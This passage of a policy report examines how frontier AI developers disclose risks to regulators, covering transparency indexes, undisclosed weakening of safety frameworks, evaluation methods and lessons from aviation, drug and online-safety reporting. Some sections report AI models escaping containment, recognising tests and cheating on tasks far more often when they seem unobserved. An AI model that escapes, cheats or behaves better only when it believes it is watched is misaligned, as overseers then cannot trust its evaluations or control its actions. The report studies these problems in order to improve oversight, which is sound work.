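The most detailed measure of openness is an annual index by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, giving credit for each one on which a company disclosed enough. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, so high scores are possible. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14.

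The average had been 58 a year earlier. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies in between, so the drop doesn't show that openness fell by that much. The index is also an imprecise measure of risk reporting, since about a third of the indicators concern the data, labour and computing power used to build a model.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looks more directly at safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The leading companies did better on sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+ in that category, and the other five got a D or D−. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and some run campaign groups, so the grades are informed opinions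 rather than measurements.

Both indexes depend heavily on what companies make public. A company with poor marks might still be candid in its confidential reports to Cal OES or the AI Office, but nobody outside those bodies can check. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that companies are much more candid in private. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's escapes, the AI Office judged them insufficient.

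### What developers know and leave out

Omissions are hard to measure because an outsider would need the missing information to know it was missing. Changes to safety frameworks are an exception. Companies usually keep both the old and new versions public, so a reader can list every change and count how many the company mentioned.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments from one version to the next across 12 revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with some account from the company, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Those eight contained 392 changes that mattered, for example to a threshold or to how firmly the company bound itself. The companies' accounts clearly identified 36% of these changes, mentioned only the general kind of commitment that had changed for another 34%, and left out the remaining 30%. The other four revisions were all by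 xAI, which published no account of them.

Companies were also more likely to omit changes that weakened a commitment. They failed to clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. Weakening was common, as three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened, removed or relocated them. Anthropic's account of its largest revision never mentioned that the company had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. That list would have been very useful to a register keeper.

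These figures are less reliable than they look because language models did most of the classifying, and no human other than Zhu independently checked it. The second set of models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had identified a change clearly or only in general terms, but agreed much more about which changes it had left out entirely.

Companies can also leave changes unmentioned without breaking the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of every altered commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of altered commitments in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those made after. These figures cover only three revisions before and five after, so the difference means little, but they show no sign that the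 law helped.

An official can compare two versions without the company's help, so these omissions mainly create extra work for the government rather than deprive it of information. (This isn't possible for a separate Anthropic compliance framework, because the company has withdrawn three earlier versions.) The worry is that if companies leave out unflattering changes that anyone could find, they may be no more forthcoming about test results that nobody else can see. Zhu doesn't infer that companies mean to hide anything, and the staff who write these accounts may just be keener to describe what they added.

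Before the new laws took effect, few developers had promised to tell governments about dangerous models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for such promises at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found them at only two. Anthropic said it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share relevant information" if a model posed a serious risk that it had not mitigated. The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five.

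SB 53 has since required incident reports, but it does not separately require companies to tell the state when a model crosses one of their own danger thresholds. In July 2026 the institute was still urging OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when this happens.

Companies have been more willing to report on their customers than on themselves. OpenAI has regularly published accounts of how it disrupts malicious use since February 2024, naming groups linked to foreign states, and Anthropic published two similar reports in 2025. These reports are valuable for a register's entries on misuse, but they describe a company catching wrongdoers, which is much easier to publish than a failure by its own model or staff.

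### Answers too vague to use

Developers usually publish test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many evaluations on their main models but gave limited information about the methods and too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability, and an official who doesn't know about the overlap can't correct for it.

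Thresholds in safety frameworks have a similar problem. Zhu cites Google DeepMind, which used to define one danger level by whether a model was substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The company dropped the "2x" example and changed the baseline to "historical rates", while its announcement described the levels as "sharpened". The new threshold is much harder for an official to check because it gives neither the size of the speedup nor the period to compare it with.

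Some of the vagueness comes from the laws. California's law doesn't specify what developers' summaries of internal use must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have little guidance on what to disclose, and proposes that they report each internal model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and how the company governs it. Capabilities and safeguards are fields in a risk register, so a standard form with these headings would help officials even if companies had nothing new to reveal.

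### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

A dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 shows how much can depend on unclear wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable coding agent to date. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Under SB 53, large developers must follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI broke the law if the accusation is correct.

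OpenAI did add safeguards against people misusing the model. According to *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

OpenAI denied the breach, arguing that the framework requires this second kind of safeguard only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified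 the meaning in the safety report it released with the model and was "confident in our compliance".

Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no court or regulator appears to have decided the question.

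OpenAI may have always intended its rule to be read this way, but a company that can explain its rule on the day it releases a model can fit the rule to the model. The safety report did let outsiders see how OpenAI had rated the model and why it thought the extra safeguards unnecessary. SB 53's approach of published commitments worked in that respect, but it worked much less well for establishing whether the safeguards were adequate.

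OpenAI also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The safeguards depended on this property, which the company could only estimate, so the register entry would have been uncertain even if the framework had been perfectly clear.

### What developers don't know about their own models

A developer can have records of an incident without knowing that it happened. Anthropic's first search for escapes missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find a fourth case, from January 2026, until August, when it was gathering material for METR. If California had asked in July how many such incidents there had been, Anthropic could have honestly answered three.

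Anthropic could correct that mistake by searching again. Errors in the tests are harder to correct, and two of them tend to make a model look safer than it is.

#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. If a model behaves better when it notices these clues, its developer may honestly report good behaviour in tests even though the model acts differently for customers.

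In at least some tests, models now almost routinely recognise that they are being tested. The UK government's testers gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

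That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. A small experiment on another Anthropic model suggests that awareness can matter a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then repeating it with one extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

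The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could understate a model's tendency to cheat by a factor of about five. The 34% could also be too low, since the model may have suspected a test even without the extra line.

A developer could help readers by estimating how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that this awareness had influenced something the model did in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an official who reads the audit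 knows that the results are less reliable than they look but not how far to adjust them. It isn't clear from outside whether Anthropic left out an estimate or never made one.

#### Tests that don't bring out what a model can do

Evaluation awareness mainly distorts measurements of how a model chooses to behave. Measurements of what it can do have another weakness because testers see only the abilities they manage to bring out. Bringing out these abilities, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing better instructions, giving the model suitable tools, allowing it more time and attempts, and removing safeguards that would make it refuse. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the cyber safeguards it applies to its released models. This is standard practice because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task.

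A test with too little elicitation underestimates what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of break-in on 5% of independent attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10), and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50).

Real attackers may also have better tools and more patience than the testers did. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks from letting models use more computing power while working out an answer. A developer that tests on a small budget will therefore understate what a well-funded user could get from the same model. Even a thorough result becomes outdated as people find better ways to use the model, even if the developer doesn't change it.

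To judge a report of "no dangerous capability found", an official would need to know how many attempts the testers made, how much computing and which tools they used, and how they treated refusals. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend not to give this kind of methodological detail.

### Which faults can penalties fix?

Penalties work best against omission, because a company that knows about an escape and says nothing has chosen to do so, and a large enough fine can change that choice. But the company will also consider its chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $100,000. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face an expected cost of up to €30 million. The chance of getting caught depends on whistleblowers, auditors, victims and government testers.

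Penalties can reduce vagueness only after a legislature or regulator has specified what a clear answer looks like. Until then, fines may only encourage vaguer frameworks. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a framework and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written accounts did not clearly identify two of them. Regulators could similarly require companies to report the number of attempts and the computing budget with their test results, and fine companies that omit them.

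Gaps caused by ignorance are the hardest to fix with penalties. A ban on false statements doesn't cover honest mistakes. A duty to assess risk, like the EU's, does more, because the AI Office can fine a company that ran no tests or ran careless ones. The threat of a fine could lead companies to make more test attempts, use better tools and search their logs a second time. But companies can't use a test that models don't recognise as a test, or the measure of long-range autonomy that OpenAI said it lacked, until someone invents them. A company that faces penalties for what its tests reveal also has a reason to test less.

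## Can a duty to report discourage developers from testing?

Economists have studied compelled disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Their work suggests that companies may sometimes disclose risks without a law requiring it, and that a badly designed law could leave them with less to disclose.

### Why silence can push companies to disclose

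A company has reason to reveal what it knows if its audience can check its claims and treats silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the claim, so the seller does best to state the true number.

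Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. He meant these games to describe regulated firms dealing with their regulators as well as salesmen dealing with customers.

Suppose five developers have each tested a model and found hazard scores of 1 (safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. If nobody publishes, an official assumes the average, 3, for each. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 therefore gain by publishing. The average among the other three is then 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. That raises the average to 4.5, and the developer with a 4 publishes. Only the developer with a 5 is still silent, and the official can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

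A government would hardly need disclosure duties if unravelling worked for frontier AI, but Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that it requires several strong assumptions and often fails in practice. Restaurants, for example, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until a law made them. The basic result assumes that disclosure has no downside and that quality runs along a single scale. Neither assumption holds for frontier AI, since publishing a test result can expose trade secrets or help attackers, and one model can be safer than another on biology but worse on hacking.

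### When "we didn't test" is a believable excuse

Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the company has something to reveal. Milgrom assumed that the decision-maker could detect any withholding, and left open the case where they could not.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. Smith explains one answer in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

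Suppose there are five more developers that have run no tests, and their models have an average hazard score of 3. If the developers with scores of 4 and 5 stay silent, the average for all seven silent developers is (5 × 3 + 4 + 5) / 7, or about 3.4. Those two developers now look better by staying silent, while the developer with a 3 still publishes. Unravelling therefore stops with the two worst results hidden.

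If the developers had already tested, a disclosure duty would make them report those two results, as intended. But developers decide whether to test knowing that they would have to report what they find.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) found, paradoxically, that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." Their model treats testing as free, according to Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well test and disclose what it finds. With a well-enforced duty, buyers can infer that a silent seller did not test, because it would have had to disclose any result. The seller can then choose not to test, and buyers will assume average quality.

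In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) extended the argument to tests that cost money. A firm that is free to stay silent can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If it doesn't test, it has no result to publish, and buyers may suspect it of hiding a bad one. A disclosure duty removes both of these reasons to test, so fewer firms do. Some still test because knowing their product's risk lets them set a more profitable price.

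Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the public could be better off with or without the duty. The advantage of having no duty is that more firms test, and those with good results publish them. But the keeper of a risk register mainly needs the bad results, so repealing the duty would do little to improve the register, even if it led to more testing.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet about what they find investigate too much, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat reply that this depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same information. They give the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. If buyers must be shown any surveyor's report, an owner with strong suspicions may decide not to hire a surveyor,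 and buyers then can't tell that owner from one with no particular reason to worry.

This version of the problem is the most worrying for AI. A developer whose engineers notice odd network traffic has more reason than its rivals to look for an escape. But a duty to report confirmed escapes would also give it more reason to avoid confirming one.

### A worked example

Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a serious hazard. Finding the hazard is worth 20, because the developer can fix it before it causes an expensive accident. Reporting it costs the developer 30 in delays, bad publicity and attention from regulators.

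Without a duty to report, the average gain from testing is 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3, so the developer tests, fixes any hazard and tells nobody. With the duty, the average gain is 0.2 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −3, so the developer doesn't test. The government still gets no report, and any hazard goes undiscovered.

Other rules change the sum:

| Rule | Testing pays | Not testing pays | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
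| No duty | 3 | 0 | Developer tests but doesn't report |
| Duty to report | −3 | 0 | Developer doesn't test |
| Duties to report and to test, with an expected penalty of 5 for not testing | −3 | −5 | Developer tests and reports |
| Duty to report, plus a government test that is certain to find any hazard | −3 | −6 | Developer tests and reports |
| Duty to report, with the cost of reporting cut to 10 | 1 | 0 | Developer tests and reports |

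The expected penalty for not testing has to exceed 3. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine itself must exceed 30.

The government test gives the developer a reason to run its own, because the hazard may be found even if the developer doesn't test. The table assumes that when officials find the hazard, the developer bears the cost of 30 and learns of it too late to gain the 20, so not testing costs an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The government's test needs only a better than even chance of finding the hazard to change the developer's decision. If officials shared their findings early enough for the developer to gain the 20, the developer would do better to leave the testing to them, at an average cost of 2, and the government would still learn of the hazard.

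#### Why punishing concealment isn't enough

The table assumes that developers obey the duty to report, but a developer could also test and hide the result. If the expected penalty for hiding a hazard is 10, testing and hiding has an expected net gain of 0.2 × (20 − 10) − 1 = 1, so the developer does that. Once the expected penalty passes 15, testing and hiding has an expected net loss, and the developer stops testing. In this example, even a very large penalty for concealment won't produce a report by itself. The government gets a report only if the expected penalty is above 30 for hiding a hazard and above 3 for not testing.

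Penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure when the money goes to buyers. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) found that a seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. This is probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have that effect.

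#### What a duty to test has to specify

A developer can satisfy a loosely written duty with a token test. If that test costs 0.1 and has a 1% chance of finding the hazard, the developer's expected payoff is 0.01 × (20 − 30) − 0.1 = −0.2, a much smaller loss than the −3 from a proper test. The developer can also truthfully report that it looked and found nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but that regulators don't know enough to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test the durability of the cables. Regulating AI testing would be harder because regulators would have to set the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

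#### Making reports cheaper

A government can also encourage testing by making reports less costly. In the example, testing becomes worthwhile again once a report costs less than 15. Confidentiality is the obvious way to lower that cost. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if the findings stay private.

Competition can also discourage developers from issuing public warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can't warn others about a dangerous capability without revealing evidence of its own progress, which may prompt a rival to speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce the chance that a warning prompts a rival to speed up. However,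 customers and outside researchers don't hear a confidential warning either.

### How the example applies to California and the EU

SB 53's duty to summarise "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use resembles the second row of the table. A large developer's safety framework can add something like a penalty for not testing, because California can fine the developer for skipping tests it promised in the framework. But a developer can promise fewer tests if it expects the resulting reports to harm its interests.

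If each unit in the example is $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation is 1 unit, less than the 3 units needed even if the state catches every offender. Confidentiality probably does more than the fine to protect testing, because a private summary to Cal OES harms a developer much less than a public admission.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the third row, because it requires providers to evaluate their models. If each unit is worth €1 million, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face an expected fine of up to ten times what the example requires, even with only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The AI Office would still have to recognise when a test was only a token one, and the Act's research exemption may exclude some tests of unreleased models.

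### Other reasons developers test

The example leaves out many reasons developers have to test. A company that has promised tests in a published framework would embarrass itself by skipping them, and an accident could ruin its reputation. These reasons would outweigh the cost of reporting only if they raised the value of finding the hazard from 20 to above 35.

Customers could change the result more easily. The test has an 80% chance of finding no hazard, so if a clean result were worth more than 3.75 in sales, testing would be worthwhile despite the duty (0.8 × 3.75 = 3). Developers also need to know what a model can do in order to improve and sell it, and tests of programming skill reveal much about hacking skill. This argument is weaker for work that doesn't help sales, such as searching old logs for escapes.

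The effect of a disclosure duty on testing depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the duty makes no difference to testing, because buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. This assumes the firm can pay, and a start-up could not pay for a catastrophe costing billions. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, their model again predicts that a disclosure duty reduces testing.

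Companies may also fear creating evidence against themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. It argues for requiring documentation that outsiders can scrutinize, so that companies can no longer protect themselves by keeping poor records.

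### Is there evidence of this among AI developers?

It is unproven that a duty to report discourages AI developers from testing. Ding's argument is purely theoretical, and the evidence on lawyers and insurers shows only that companies have a motive to avoid knowledge.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against the idea that a duty to report discourages testing. With SB 53 in force, the company searched its transcripts for escapes and published embarrassing findings. But SB 53 probably didn't require it to report any of those cases, so the search was unlikely to lead to a compulsory report. The Hugging Face incident had also made it awkward for a leading developer not to search.

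A better study would compare how often and how thoroughly large developers assessed their internal models before and after January 2026. Smaller frontier developers, which don't have to send summaries, could serve as a comparison group. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the summaries are confidential, and Cal OES would struggle too, since it has no record of tests that companies decided not to run.

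## How have other regulators learned about risk from company reports?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but airlines, drug makers and chemical companies have had to report safety problems for decades. Regulators in those industries have had time to find out what the reports miss. Online safety regulation is newer, but it is a close comparison because Ofcom publishes a register of online risks.

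### Ofcom's register came before the company assessments

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom itself to assess, across the industry, how illegal content and content harmful to children could hurt people in the UK. Ofcom must publish its findings in a register and keep its assessments up to date. It must also identify which characteristics of a service, such as its features, users and business model, affect each risk.

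Ofcom's *Register of Risks* (2024) covers illegal content and groups more than 130 offences into 17 kinds of harm, from terrorism to animal cruelty. Ofcom drew on over 1,000 sources, including academic research, its own surveys, police and other government bodies, charities and the online services themselves. It issued a call for evidence in July 2022 and then consulted twice. The main consultation, in November 2023, received 199 responses.

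Much of this evidence could not have come from any single company. Ofcom's survey found that 87% of adult internet users had come across a scam online, and that a quarter of those people had lost money. The NSPCC, a children's charity, contributed figures from police records showing more than 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24, up 89% since 2017/18. Offenders also move between services, for instance from a social network where they find a child to an encrypted messaging app, so each company may see only part of the crime.

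Companies had until 16 March 2025 to complete their first illegal-content assessments under the Act, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). Ofcom had published the register three months earlier. The information mostly flowed from the regulator to the companies, which must take account of Ofcom's risk factors when they assess their own services.

Ofcom acknowledges that the register has gaps. It had less evidence on search engines than on social media, and little on some offences, such as those involving extreme pornography. It did not take limited evidence to mean there was no harm, and filled some gaps with its own judgement, investigative journalism and podcasts. Researchers had studied large services with public posts much more than other kinds. A frontier AI register would have a worse version of this problem, because outside researchers can't study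 a model that only its developer's staff can use.

Ofcom's register does cite one AI developer's own account, the report OpenAI published with GPT-4, in which testers found that an early version could encourage self-harm. This disclosure supplied a useful fact, although OpenAI published it voluntarily.

Ofcom's register would fill only some of the nine fields in an AI entry. It describes in detail the harms and how they come about, but leaves each company to estimate the harms' likelihood and impact on its own services.

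### What the company assessments added

In 2025 Ofcom used information notices to collect 104 risk assessment records. The law firm Katten reports in *New Year New Risk Assessment* that 72 covered illegal content and 32 covered risks to children, that almost all arrived on time, and that many were of high quality.

The assessments also had serious weaknesses. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that 69 of the 104 named nobody as responsible for the assessment, and that companies often gave too little evidence for rating a risk as low. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) asked companies to show why they had confidence in their safeguards, a question that AI developers also find easy to answer badly.

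A summary by the trade association techUK, *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025), reports that no service had rated itself as high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) gives that content a 29-page chapter. If Ofcom had compiled its register from the companies' ratings, it would have recorded no service as high risk for this serious danger to children.

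Some of those low ratings may have been right, because a service can have good safeguards or few young users. But the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, argues in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) that platforms systematically downplay their risks. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) partly supports that view. After reviewing more than 100 assessments, totalling over 10,000 pages, Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about theirs. All 11 sent revised versions or more information, and Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content. Ofcom then demanded a second year's assessments from 30 companies.

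So the reports became more useful after a regulator with its own view of the risks read them and objected. More useful reports have not necessarily made children safer. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) describes a review of the first nine months of the child-safety duties, which found no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content. The companies' reports alone could not have established whether that share had changed.

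Ofcom plans to publish a revised children's register by January 2027, about 21 months after the original. A frontier AI register would need more frequent revisions because its entries would go out of date quickly.

### Aviation collects near misses as well as accidents

European aviation law imposes a much wider reporting duty than any of the AI laws. Since November 2015, aviation professionals and companies have had to report "occurrences", events that endanger an aircraft or people, or could do so if not corrected. *Legal framework*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that a separate regulation lists the occurrences they must report. The reporter therefore has less to decide than an AI developer that must judge whether deception "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

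Reports are due within 72 hours. The company then has 30 days to send the authorities a preliminary analysis and three months from the initial report to send a final one, though it can get an extension. National authorities pass the reports to a central European repository. Cal OES, by comparison, gets one short statement and whatever the developer later chooses to add.

The rules also protect the people who report. Under a principle called "just culture", employers and governments may not punish staff for honest mistakes that are in line with their experience and training. The protection doesn't cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Authorities must keep personal details out of their databases and use the reports to improve safety rather than to assign blame.

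The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) looks at how well the regulation worked between 2015 and 2019. The number of reports reaching the repository each year rose from just over 200,000 to 291,458. More flights would have produced some of the increase, but it exceeded a forecast based on traffic and earlier trends. The reports were also about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation. The Commission thought better reporting might have helped to reduce accidents, but could not be certain.

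No one can tell from a rising number of reports what share of dangerous events gets reported. When the evaluators asked, 45 of 71 stakeholders believed that the system collected all dangerous events, and 41 of 71 thought the reports gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. National authorities were more confident than the industry, which should worry the authorities because companies are better placed to know what they haven't reported.

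Eleven member states had failed to name a body to enforce just culture, and only four of 31 industry participants at a workshop knew whether their country had one. Many companies complained that they heard nothing back, and 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports. Authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyse them. California has not yet had this problem, but a wider definition of an incident would make it more likely.

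#### Scoring an accident that didn't happen

The regulation also called for a common way to score risk. The Commission developed a scheme by its 2017 deadline but had not finished writing it into law when it published the evaluation. European authorities have used the scheme since January 2023, more than eight years after the regulation passed.

The assessor first identifies the worst accident likely to have resulted if the occurrence had escalated. The assessor then estimates how close the occurrence came to that accident by checking which safety barriers failed and which remained. Two near misses at the same distance can therefore get different scores, depending on whether a controller had already noticed the conflict or only luck kept the aircraft apart.

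This scoring would suit AI escapes well. An official could give a low score to an agent that got past one barrier but still faced three more, and a high score to one that stopped only because it had found its test answers. The official would need to know what each barrier was and whether it held.

#### Evidence that doesn't come from the reporter

Aviation safety relies on more than occurrence reports. EU countries must maintain accident investigation authorities that are independent of airlines and regulators, and their investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders themselves. A European programme called Data4Safety aims to combine occurrence reports with flight data, air traffic surveillance and weather records. Radar data may show a near collision that neither pilot reported.

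Regulators can also get information before anything goes wrong. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technologies. Kolt and colleagues warn that without comparable information about frontier AI, officials can't assess its risks for themselves.

### How many side effects go unreported?

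Medicine has the best measurements of what a reporting system misses. In the United States, drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious and unexpected adverse reaction within 15 days of learning of it. But a doctor or patient usually notices the reaction first, and most of them have no duty to report it, so a company can fully comply with the law and still report only a small share of the reactions that occur.

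*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Under-reporting was only somewhat lower for serious reactions. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. In five general practice studies, the rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for reactions overall, but in five hospital studies the rate for serious reactions was still 95%.

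An official can't correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor. The true total is about 5.6 times the number of reports if 82% of reactions go unreported, but 50 times if 98% do.

The 94% figure is old and mostly reflects busy doctors who may never have suspected the drug. It isn't an estimate for AI developers, whereas SB 53 puts a legal duty on a company with a safety team. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between underreporting and what health professionals know and believe about reporting. A fine would do little to make a doctor report a side effect they don't recognise, or a developer report a warning sign it misses.

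#### Searching medical records instead of waiting

Voluntary reports are particularly bad at revealing that a drug causes more of a common illness. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, stayed on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system to actively look for such effects.

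The FDA piloted Sentinel, its system for monitoring drug safety, from 2009 and launched it in full in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers and answer the FDA's queries with totals rather than names. For example, the FDA can ask how many people had strokes after starting a certain drug, then compare the rate with that for another drug. It can't do this with voluntary reports because they don't show how many people took each drug.

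Sentinel can also help show when reports make a drug look more dangerous than it is. After the FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. It used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the standard drug. The combined rate of bleeding in the gut and brain was roughly twice as high on warfarin. Doctors had probably reported a larger share of the bleeds on dabigatran because the drug was unfamiliar.

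That comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. A larger FDA study of Medicare patients later found more gut bleeding but less brain bleeding among those taking dabigatran. The records also needed careful analysis, but without them the FDA would have had only the alarming reports.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

Chemical regulation provides the clearest warning that a company may know of a risk and not report it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. As with SB 53, the company is the first to judge whether its information meets the standard.

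DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in water and human blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one had passed it to her fetus. By 1991 it had information that PFOA in local drinking water exceeded the company's own guideline for the community. The EPA received this information in March 2001, from a lawyer who represented local residents and had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit.

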